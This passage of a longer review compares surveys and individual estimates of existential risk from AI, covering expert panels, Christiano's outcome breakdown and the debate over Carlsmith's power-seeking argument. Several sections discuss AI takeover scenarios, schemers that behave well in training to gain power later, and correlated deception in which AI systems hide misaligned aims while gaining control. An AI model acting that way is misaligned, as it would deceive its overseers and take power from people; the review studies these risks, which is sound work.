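Three of the scenarios ("Superintelligence", influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals) involve misaligned systems that take some or all control of the future. Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's probabilities for these three and found a median total of 50%. Adding the three separate medians instead gives only 30% to 37.5%, which understates how much of the risk the typical researcher attributed to them. The share for misalignment as a whole may be higher than 50%, because some respondents may have had other misalignment scenarios in mind when they chose "other".

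Respondents assigned a large share of the risk to "other." Some described the scenarios they had in mind, and most of these had no public write-up. Dividing the risk only among well-known threat models would therefore have left out much of what the researchers feared.

Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that respondents may have come to expect other scenarios to happen first, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they had come to doubt a sudden jump in capabilities. Nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and their arrival alone could have reduced the share of "Superintelligence". The 69% figure depends on respondents remembering their earlier estimates.

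These answers don't show how researchers divide misalignment itself, because goal misgeneralization, deceptive alignment and value drift were not separate options. The influence-seeking scenario usually involves deception, but so can "Superintelligence", and goal misgeneralization could contribute to both. Value drift had no obvious place on the list. The "easy-to-measure goals" scenario covers only some specification gaming, because the exclusion clause removes cases where specification gaming leads to a takeover by influence-seeking AIs. Its median of 10% to 12.5% is therefore an estimate for one path that specification gaming could take. Someone who considered specification gaming the main cause of every AI takeover could still have given this scenario a low probability.

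Clarke and colleagues published only a shortened version of the results. They had not registered hypotheses or methods in advance, and said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. In a reply to a critic, they called the results "signposts" to the scenarios people find most plausible. That seems right, because the survey is good evidence that safety researchers in 2020 no longer shared one main story about AI catastrophe, but the scenarios' medians were at most 2.5 points apart, too close to rank them reliably.

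### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked a narrower pair of questions. He sent them to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons:

| Reason for the loss | Median | Mean |
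|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | 30% | about 40% |

These are unconditional probabilities, and they overlap heavily, because a catastrophe counts in both rows if a lack of research left the system misaligned.

Comments from two respondents help explain the difference between the rows. Bensinger explained that "enough" research meant an enormous effort, such as ten thousand leading researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before the arrival of artificial general intelligence. A respondent who gave 20% for insufficient research and 90% for unintended behaviour thought such research was necessary but not sufficient. Another, who gave 26% and 66%, listed three reasons why research might not help: developers might apply the solution badly or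 not at all, safe systems might be less capable and lose out to competitors, or the problem might have no solution. These respondents expected misaligned systems, but partly because of competition and carelessness, which a list of technical causes would leave out.

A few people gave insufficient research a higher figure than unintended behaviour. One gave them 10% and 5% respectively, reasoning that a truly massive research effort might also fix coordination failures, including those that lead to nuclear war. The research question is about what could have prevented the loss, while the other is closer to being about what caused it, so people can agree about the cause and still give different answers about prevention.

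Respondents from MIRI gave a median of 70% on the question about unintended behaviour, while those from OpenAI gave 26%. But only five people said they worked at MIRI, and 17 of the 44 respondents gave no affiliation. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his question about research, but only 11 of the 19 respondents who met his criteria did.

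The two surveys also conflict on the size of the risk. Respondents to the survey by Clarke and colleagues gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, including misuse and war. Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% and a mean of about 40% for unintended behaviour alone, although this is only part of the total risk. MIRI's staff explain some of the difference, since they were five of the 27 people who named an affiliation in Bensinger's survey but only one of 43 in the earlier one. However, the median was still 26% after Bensinger excluded MIRI and the respondents who named no affiliation. He suspected that the earlier survey's answer list had encouraged low estimates, because it offered fourteen choices below 10% and only two above 90%. He also acknowledged that respondents who knew his views might have given him higher estimates. Because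 the surveys conflict, dividing a probability from one by a total from the other would not give a meaningful share.

### Has anyone repeated the exercise?

Both surveys record views from before ChatGPT, DeepMind's review of threat models and nearly all the experiments on deception in large language models. No later published survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers to assume a catastrophe and divide the risk among scenarios in the same way.

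Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* reached 107 people in late 2022, but asked about the total risk, its timing and what to fund. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger panel rated 24 risks separately.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's survey, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), comes closest to dividing misalignment into separate mechanisms. They collected 79 sets of likelihood ratings from AI practitioners, academics and risk analysts. Outer misalignment, in which a system misreads its objective or pursues it harmfully, received an average likelihood rating of 74 out of 100. Influence-seeking averaged 65, and inner misalignment, in which the trained model develops an aim of its own, averaged 57. Outer misalignment is roughly specification gaming, and inner misalignment is close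 to goal misgeneralization.

The order of the ratings is suggestive, but they are not shares of the total risk. They add up to 196 because Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each item independently. Respondents also did not have to assume that a catastrophe had happened, so a high rating could mean that a problem is common rather than that it is likely to destroy humanity.

The most recent survey to ask for a cause, Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), polled 241 language models rather than researchers. It asked which of four causes would most likely be the primary one if AI led to human extinction or a similar disempowerment. "Rogue AI" received 88% of the answers, competition in an AI race 10%, organisational failures 1% and malicious use close to none. The 88% is not comparable with the 50% that researchers gave to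 misaligned AI in 2020, because each model had to choose a single cause. If every model had rated rogue AI only slightly more likely than the alternatives, it would still have received all the answers. The category also combined flawed objectives, goal drift, power-seeking and deception, so the survey doesn't show how the risk divides among them. Kauk warns that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, since the models' training data probably included published surveys of human experts.

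## What do larger expert panels say?

In 2026, two expert panels published estimates that compare AI risks by source. One judged 24 risks separately over five years, and the other forecast AI disasters of several sizes, some as late as 2100. In 2020, safety researchers had assumed that an AI catastrophe had happened and divided responsibility for it among mechanisms. Neither panel did this, so their figures are not conditional shares, but they help compare misuse with misalignment over the next few years.

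### How the Delphi study worked

Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues ran the first panel and published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It was a Delphi study with three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw how everyone else had answered, with anonymous written reasons, and could revise their own answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Almost half of those who named an employer worked at a university, and only nine worked at a company building the most advanced AI.

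The 24 risks are the subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. Experts rated only the risks they considered within their expertise, so the number of raters varies by risk: 125 for misalignment, 120 for dangerous capabilities, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 for environmental harm.

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Ten points on the top level meant a 10% chance of catastrophe. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments carry on as they are, with no new AI-specific precautions. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies.

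These are the experts' average probabilities of catastrophe for six of the risks, with 95% intervals where the study's main results include them:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
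| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The 17% for misalignment is the sum of the 9% that remained and the reported fall of 8 percentage points. The order of the first five rows is not reliable, because the interval for weapons and cyberattacks contains the estimates for the other four, and the groups who rated each risk only partly overlapped.

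Mitigation cuts the risks from misuse and misalignment by a little under half each, so the comparison between them hardly changes. It cuts the risk from competitive dynamics by more, nearly 60%. Saeri and colleagues caution against concluding that races between developers are therefore the easiest problem to fix. Experts may have thought some risks easier to reduce, or expected work on them to be under way already, and a risk that starts higher also has further to fall.

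### What counted as a catastrophe

A catastrophe in this study can be much less severe than an existential catastrophe, and it can take more forms. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy. Catastrophe is the top rating on the scale, so human extinction gets the same rating as a $100 billion loss. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that any one kind of harm reached. An expert could therefore give a risk a high chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die from it.

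This helps to explain why environmental harm still had a 12% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations in place, compared with 9% for misalignment. The category covers the energy that data centres consume and the materials and carbon that go into AI hardware. Such damage could conceivably reach $100 billion without threatening humanity's survival, so the ranking is weak evidence of which is the greater existential risk.

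The thresholds for different kinds of harm are not equivalent either. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testing the survey on six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

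Experts also measured harm in different ways. One judged AI discrimination by its yearly cost across the whole economy, while others might have looked for a single disaster. Another asked whether harm meant all the damage or only the damage beyond what would have happened without AI, and gave the example of a statistical formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. The formula overestimates some patients' kidney function, so they miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, some of them might have missed out anyway. The number of deaths attributed to the formula therefore depends on the alternative used for comparison.

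### Why experts split over misalignment

The study also ranks the risks by mean severity, which multiplies each level of harm (from 1 to 5) by its probability and adds up the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

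Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest score at 3.49, followed by power centralization at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Misalignment was not in the top five, although experts gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than they gave false information. They must therefore have expected misalignment to do less harm than false information in cases short of catastrophe.

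The written comments on misalignment fit this pattern. Some experts thought it unlikely but "rapidly catastrophic" if it occurred, while others found it implausible with current kinds of AI. One expected that by 2030 models might complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and could then sustain sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. A sceptic replied, in effect, that any harm would come from human values imprinted on the model, not from goals of its own. A middle position was that small failures across many agents could cost billions without amounting to a catastrophe. One expert listed goal drift among the problems that would remain after mitigation, but the panel did not rate value drift separately.

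Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over the chance of catastrophe, which the average of about 17% doesn't show. This disagreement was wider for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization than for risks like cybercrime, where there are past cases to base estimates on.

### Overlapping risks and the missing total

Dangerous capabilities, the risk at the top of the table, covers systems that can deceive, design weapons, hack or copy themselves. The resulting harm may come from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident, so the category doesn't help separate misuse from misalignment. It can also overlap with other categories, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could also count under weapons, and a misaligned system that deceives its developers could also count under misalignment.

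The paper is inconsistent about whether its risk categories are mutually exclusive. In the supplement, Saeri and colleagues describe the taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive. In the main text, they explain that its compilers put each risk in the most relevant category but did not treat the categories as exclusive. The second description fits the numbers better. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which adds up to at least 180%. That is possible only if several catastrophes can happen in the same five years, or if one catastrophe can count under several categories.

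The researchers did not ask the panel how likely at least one catastrophe was, and the averages allow a very wide range of answers. The probability could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities, if catastrophes from the other risks happened only when that one did. If instead 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), MIT Sloan's announcement of the study, advises against combining the figures because the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect each other. For the same reasons, dividing one risk's figure by the sum of all 24 would not give that risk's share of the total.

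### Were the experts too worried?

The figures may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists rated each risk and may be especially concerned about their own field. The participants were also not proven forecasters. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Forecasters in tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though their estimates are lower partly because the tournaments' definition of a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths.

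One question got around the problem of specialists rating their own subjects. All the experts saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. These were the most common choices:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
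| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Misalignment was again outside the top five, which included two forms of misuse, weapons and disinformation. If the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them. Even the leading risk was chosen only about twice that often, so the panel had no common view of what to fear most. The experts' concerns also did not always match the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

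### Wave 9 of the forecasting panel

The second panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about disasters involving AI. It published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

The smaller kind of disaster was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's forecast was 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters saw a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, although they are usually cautious about extreme outcomes. But an event that kills 50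 people is not very extreme, since industrial accidents have killed far more.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Transport accidents and people deliberately turning AI into a weapon ranked lower.

This ranking is based on where the harm would appear, which doesn't correspond neatly to mechanisms. Suppose an AI system running a power grid causes a deadly blackout. The failure would be a mistake in DeepMind's sense if the system misjudged demand in unusual weather, but specification gaming if it had learned to meet a cost target by letting the backup supply run down. A cyberattack is normally misuse, but an AI agent might also launch one that nobody asked for. Misalignment isn't named among the five leading sources, though it could contribute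 to any of them.

The position of infrastructure errors contrasts with the view of DeepMind's safety team, which expected mistakes to be much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. The low threshold may explain much of this difference. An ordinary engineering failure can kill 50 people, but it is harder to see how one would threaten a whole society, the scale of harm that most concerned the DeepMind team.

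### How much of all catastrophic risk is due to AI?

Wave 9 also asked about a far larger disaster, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause one under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These were the median answers:

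| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow so large. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

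Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, including pandemics or wars unrelated to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each expert's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. The median expert attributed about 67% of the century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

These percentages compare AI with all other sources of risk and don't divide AI risk among mechanisms, but the same difficulty about boundaries arises. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right.

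Part of this disagreement may be about labels. Suppose two forecasters both expect a 15% chance of catastrophe this century, made up of the same three parts: 6 percentage points from disasters that AI clearly causes, 5 from disasters in which it plays no part, and 4 from mixed cases, such as a nuclear war that starts partly because AI made it easier to find a rival's submarines. A forecaster who counts the mixed cases as AI catastrophes attributes 10/15 of the risk to AI, or 67%, while one who leaves them out attributes 6/15, or 40%. The institute's question was about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", which seems to favour the narrower count, but a forecaster who thinks AI will be involved in everything could easily read "directly" broadly.

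The medians also leave out a lot of variation. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Why the two studies do not line up

| | Delphi study | Wave 9, smaller event | Wave 9, global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
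| Threshold | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or comparable harm to rights, democracy or privacy | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Deaths of more than 10% of all people |
| Deadline | September 2030 | End of 2050 | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Scenarios | More or less precaution | None | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| Cause | Each of 24 risks in turn | AI of any kind | AI of any kind |

Some estimates seem to conflict only because they use different definitions of catastrophe. The Delphi experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while the wave 9 experts gave AI as a whole a 1% chance, even with rapid progress. Both estimates could be right, because the wave 9 definition requires about 800 times as many deaths.

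The panels do seem to disagree about the smaller wave 9 event, which is a better test. The experts' answers imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), and the superforecasters' imply about 18%. These figures are rough, because multiplying medians doesn't give exactly the median person's estimate. The event requires far fewer deaths than a Delphi catastrophe, has the same financial threshold, and can come from any AI source, so it should be more likely than a Delphi catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone. Yet the wave 9 experts gave it a lower probability. The Delphi experts may have been more worried because they were specialists and had to assume that nobody would take new precautions. They could also count harm to democracy or privacy, which the wave 9 question left out.

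Adding up small losses could also explain some of the difference. The wave 9 question was about an event, while the Delphi question was about harm from a risk over five years, which can include many separate incidents. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, for example, came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and wave 9 experts expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. Each of those years is well below $100 billion, but at this rate the total from 2026 onwards would pass $100 billion before 2030. Only some of this crime involves AI, but a Delphi expert who added up the years could still find a catastrophe from AI-assisted crime fairly likely, while one who had a single attack in mind would not.

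Forecasts about power centralization allow another rough comparison. The Delphi experts gave an 18% chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2030, and a global collapse of democracy would count as one. Assuming rapid progress, Wave 9 experts gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies turn authoritarian by 2040, and only a 5% chance that three or more do. That outcome is much milder than a global collapse, and it has ten more years to happen. Either the 18% mainly reflects other kinds of harm, such as financial loss, or the Delphi experts were much more pessimistic about democracy than the Wave 9 experts.

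Wave 9 also gives a hint about which Delphi scenario is more realistic. Experts and superforecasters saw an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, though this didn't count as restricting a first release because the company had already released them. If governments keep intervening, "business as usual" will become less realistic, and the column of lower Delphi estimates will be the better guide.

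### Misuse and misalignment over the next few years

Over about five years, the Delphi figures are slightly higher for misuse than for misalignment, at 21% versus about 17% under business as usual and 12% versus 9% with mitigations. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because neither category matches its mechanism exactly. The weapons and cyberattacks category omits fraud and disinformation, which the taxonomy lists as separate kinds of misuse, and includes governments' autonomous weapons programmes, which DeepMind's definition of misuse would often exclude. Misalignment also accounts for an unknown share of the risk in the dangerous capabilities category.

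Wave 9 gives weaker support. Cyberattacks and errors in infrastructure were the two leading sources of a smaller disaster, while deliberate weaponization was in the lower tier. For disasters of this size, accidents that involve neither a malicious user nor a scheming AI may rival misuse as much as misalignment does.

Misuse may come first in the short run because people who want to do harm already exist and need only a good enough tool. Most accounts of catastrophic misalignment require a system that can pursue long-term aims and get past the people overseeing it, and some of the Delphi experts doubted that AI would have goals of its own that soon. If that is the reason, the order could reverse as systems become more capable. Wave 9 experts expected a fivefold rise in catastrophic risk with rapid progress, but nobody asked them which mechanisms would cause the increase.

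The ranking may also depend on the size of the disaster. When safety researchers divided the risk of an existential catastrophe in 2020, their median answer gave half of it to three scenarios with misaligned AI and at most an eighth to misuse. This is compatible with the newer panels' results, because attackers could cause most disasters that kill a million people while misaligned systems cause most of those from which humanity never recovers.

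## How do individual researchers break down their own estimates?

Some researchers have published their own figures in enough detail to show how one person's estimates fit together, which the averages from both expert panels don't show. Most of these researchers divide the risk by outcome, by the steps of one scenario, or by the ways humanity might survive, and few divide it by mechanism.

### Christiano's overlapping outcomes

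In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, published his best guesses at the probability of three bad outcomes. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying, and 46% to humanity irreversibly damaging its future. The last two figures cover the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The outcomes overlap, so adding the three figures would count some futures more than once.

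Christiano also gave the parts of each figure. The 22% for takeover consists of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems build later. The 20% for deaths consists of 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. The 46% includes the whole 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for other lasting damage, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Rearranging these parts gives a partition:

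| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans survive those ten years | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years without a takeover | 9% |
| Other irreversible damage | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The first two rows imply that at least half of all takeovers kill most people. One reader pointed out that the share could be higher, because the 11% counts only deaths within the ten-year limit. If takeovers that kill most people later added another 3%, the share would be 14/22, or 64%. Christiano told another reader that nearly all the takeover risk falls within the ten years, but a takeover in that period could still kill people after it. He also admitted that the third row was somewhat imprecise, because he had treated the death of most humans as nearly the same thing as extinction.

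Takeover makes up 22/46 of the irreversible damage, or 48%. This is close to the median of 50% that safety researchers gave in 2020 to three scenarios with misaligned AI. In AI Impacts' *summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*, Jacob Hilton, another AI researcher, similarly attributed only around half of existential risk from AI to misalignment.

Hilton and Christiano agree less than they appear to, because the other half of their estimates covers different risks. Hilton mentioned misuse, while the largest part of Christiano's other half is the 15% for dystopias and similar failures. Christiano also said he wouldn't describe a death as "from AI" if AI only sped up the technology that caused it. Leaving out the entire 9% he gave to deaths without a takeover would raise takeover's share to 22/37, or 59%.

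Christiano's figures give little detail about what would cause a takeover. He thought it unclear whether deceptive alignment occurs at all, and he didn't divide the 22% between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. He also assumed that people make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. If they made no such effort, he would raise his figure for takeover by systems that humans build from 15% to about 50%, although he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption. He asked readers to treat all the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

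One commenter's breakdown reserves 33% for futures that fit none of its named categories. Within the rest, the commenter gave misuse a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and, if it did not, gave AI a 40% chance of taking over before anyone solved alignment. The overall probabilities are therefore 24% for takeover, about 7% for misuse and 36% for a good outcome. Misuse accounts for a little over a fifth of the combined risk from misuse and takeover, but the reserved 33% is larger than that combined risk, so it could easily change misuse's share.

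### Where Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed

Carlsmith's six-step estimate of about 5% covers only AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so it leaves out AI that empowers the wrong people and misalignment that leads to catastrophe without power-seeking. It includes systems that deceive their developers, but deception isn't essential, since a company might knowingly deploy a risky system because it is profitable or because competitors are doing the same. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

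Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), doubted that a misaligned system could get past everyone trying to stop it. The philosopher David Thorstad was far more sceptical, while the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were more worried than Carlsmith. In 2023, the company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters. Each figure after the first column assumes that the earlier steps have come true:

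| | Systems possible | Strong incentives | Hard to align | Serious failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
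| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They expected people to build such systems and to have trouble aligning them, but thought the failures would probably stay small enough to contain. Thorstad's total is tiny mostly because of two steps. He put the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive at 0.1%, and the chance of permanent disempowerment at 0.5%. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he disputes a premise behind the whole argument, that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He concludes that none of the leading defences establishes a version of this premise strong enough to support the argument.

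Lifland put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%, and the risk from Carlsmith's six-step chain to a power-seeking catastrophe at 30%. The chain therefore accounts for roughly 75% to 86% of his total. Power-seeking's share could be higher, because he thought the six steps missed some scenarios, such as people deploying systems that don't look attractive.

The first step is now the most dated part of these estimates. Aschenbrenner put the chance of such systems being possible by 2070 at only 25%, and the philosopher David Wallace put it at 10%. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years. If the first step were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same, Carlsmith's original product would rise from 5% to 8%, and Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 2%. But the other probabilities would probably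 change too, because earlier arrival leaves less time to solve alignment.

### Does a takeover need deception?

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and serious failures, but disagreed about what would happen next. He thought the catastrophe would require one of two more specific events. One is "foom", a sudden jump in capability that leaves a single system far ahead of everyone else. The other is correlated deception, in which many AI systems conceal similar misaligned aims for years while people give them more control.

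Aschenbrenner expected a misaligned system to face opposition from other AI systems, governments and companies. Countries already keep a powerful rival such as China in check, and a government could bomb a rogue system's data centres or stop shipments of chips. Without foom, escaping this opposition would require, for example, American and Chinese military systems to both fail in a similar way and hide it, which he found implausible. He thought most systems that people failed to stop would be only subtly misaligned, such as one that maximized economic output but neglected opera.

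Carlsmith replied that the systems wouldn't need to coordinate. If nobody knows how to align advanced AI, everyone who builds it will build misaligned systems, which could compete with one another and still leave humans powerless. Chimpanzees have no power over humanity, even though no single human rules the world. Several AI systems could each maximize clicks on a different website and keep one another in check, while people lost the ability to compete with any of them. Carlsmith also thought systems might take power by hacking or manipulation, without people handing it to them.

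Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagree about whether people, with whatever AI they can control, would remain strong enough to resist power-seeking AI. Aschenbrenner's view implies that nearly all the risk from such AI comes from long-term deception or a sudden jump, while Carlsmith's implies that a substantial share comes from other routes, including systems that people knowingly deploy despite the danger.

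In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith gave a probability of about 25% that a system would deceptively behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He assumed that developers use standard machine-learning methods to train a system that has goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme. He didn't assume that a catastrophe has happened, so the 25% isn't the share of AI risk that comes from scheming.

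A 25% probability of scheming could make scheming most of the total risk or less than half of it, depending on how likely systems that scheme and systems that don't are to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a schemer has a 20% chance of causing one. Scheming then contributes 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 percentage points. If systems that don't scheme have a 2% chance, they contribute 0.75 × 0.02, or 1.5 points, and scheming accounts for 77% of the total. If their chance is 10%, they contribute 7.5 points, and scheming accounts for 40%.

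### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a misleadingly small number. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares applied this objection to Carlsmith's estimate. People who want to appear reasonably uncertain tend to answer around 50% for each step, which gives a total of about 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures and suspected that it mostly reflected the method.

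Carlsmith's report had warned of this bias, but Soares thought Carlsmith had not corrected for it enough. If the first steps of a predicted disaster happen, whatever caused them will probably make the later steps likely too, so their probabilities should be much higher than 50%.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each of six steps has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. At the start, each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the six figures gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. The third then has an 89% chance, and each later step about 90%. Multiplying the first step's 50% by these updated chances gives the correct answer, 27%.

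Soares quickly estimated the three steps in Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for all six steps gave 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he had made the same mistake, and he thought the true risk was higher than either figure.

The other reviews offer some support for him. Multiplying Kokotajlo's six answers gives 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall median of 1%. These gaps show that people can give noticeably different answers depending on whether they multiply steps or judge the conclusion directly. They don't measure the bias, because medians need not multiply exactly and an overall judgment can include scenarios outside the chain.

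Carlsmith replied to Soares that some events do require many separate things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. A direct guess at the probability of such an event could easily be too high. He thought an AI catastrophe required at least three fairly separate things: advanced AI arrives, aligning it is difficult, and people fail to prevent disaster. If a hidden factor linked these steps, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or general incompetence in society's response, he wanted to name it and estimate its probability.

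Carlsmith had also tested a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This counts against the claim that six steps alone produced the low number, but not strongly, because he already knew his earlier answer and admitted that he had got used to thinking in six steps. He conceded to Soares that he might have treated a trillion-dollar AI failure and the disempowerment of humanity as too weakly connected.

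Soares also wanted people to try starting the calculation from the conditions for survival. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of disaster. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions were met, since a less competent field could still solve an easy problem. That objection is right, but Carlsmith's own estimate has the same limitation. He admitted that a catastrophe could happen even if not all six of his steps occurred, so anyone who uses either chain has to estimate what it leaves out.

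The bias can distort how researchers divide the risk because they rarely use the same method for every mechanism. If someone breaks misalignment into six steps but guesses the risk from misuse directly, the extra multiplication alone may make misalignment's share too small.

### The ways humanity could survive

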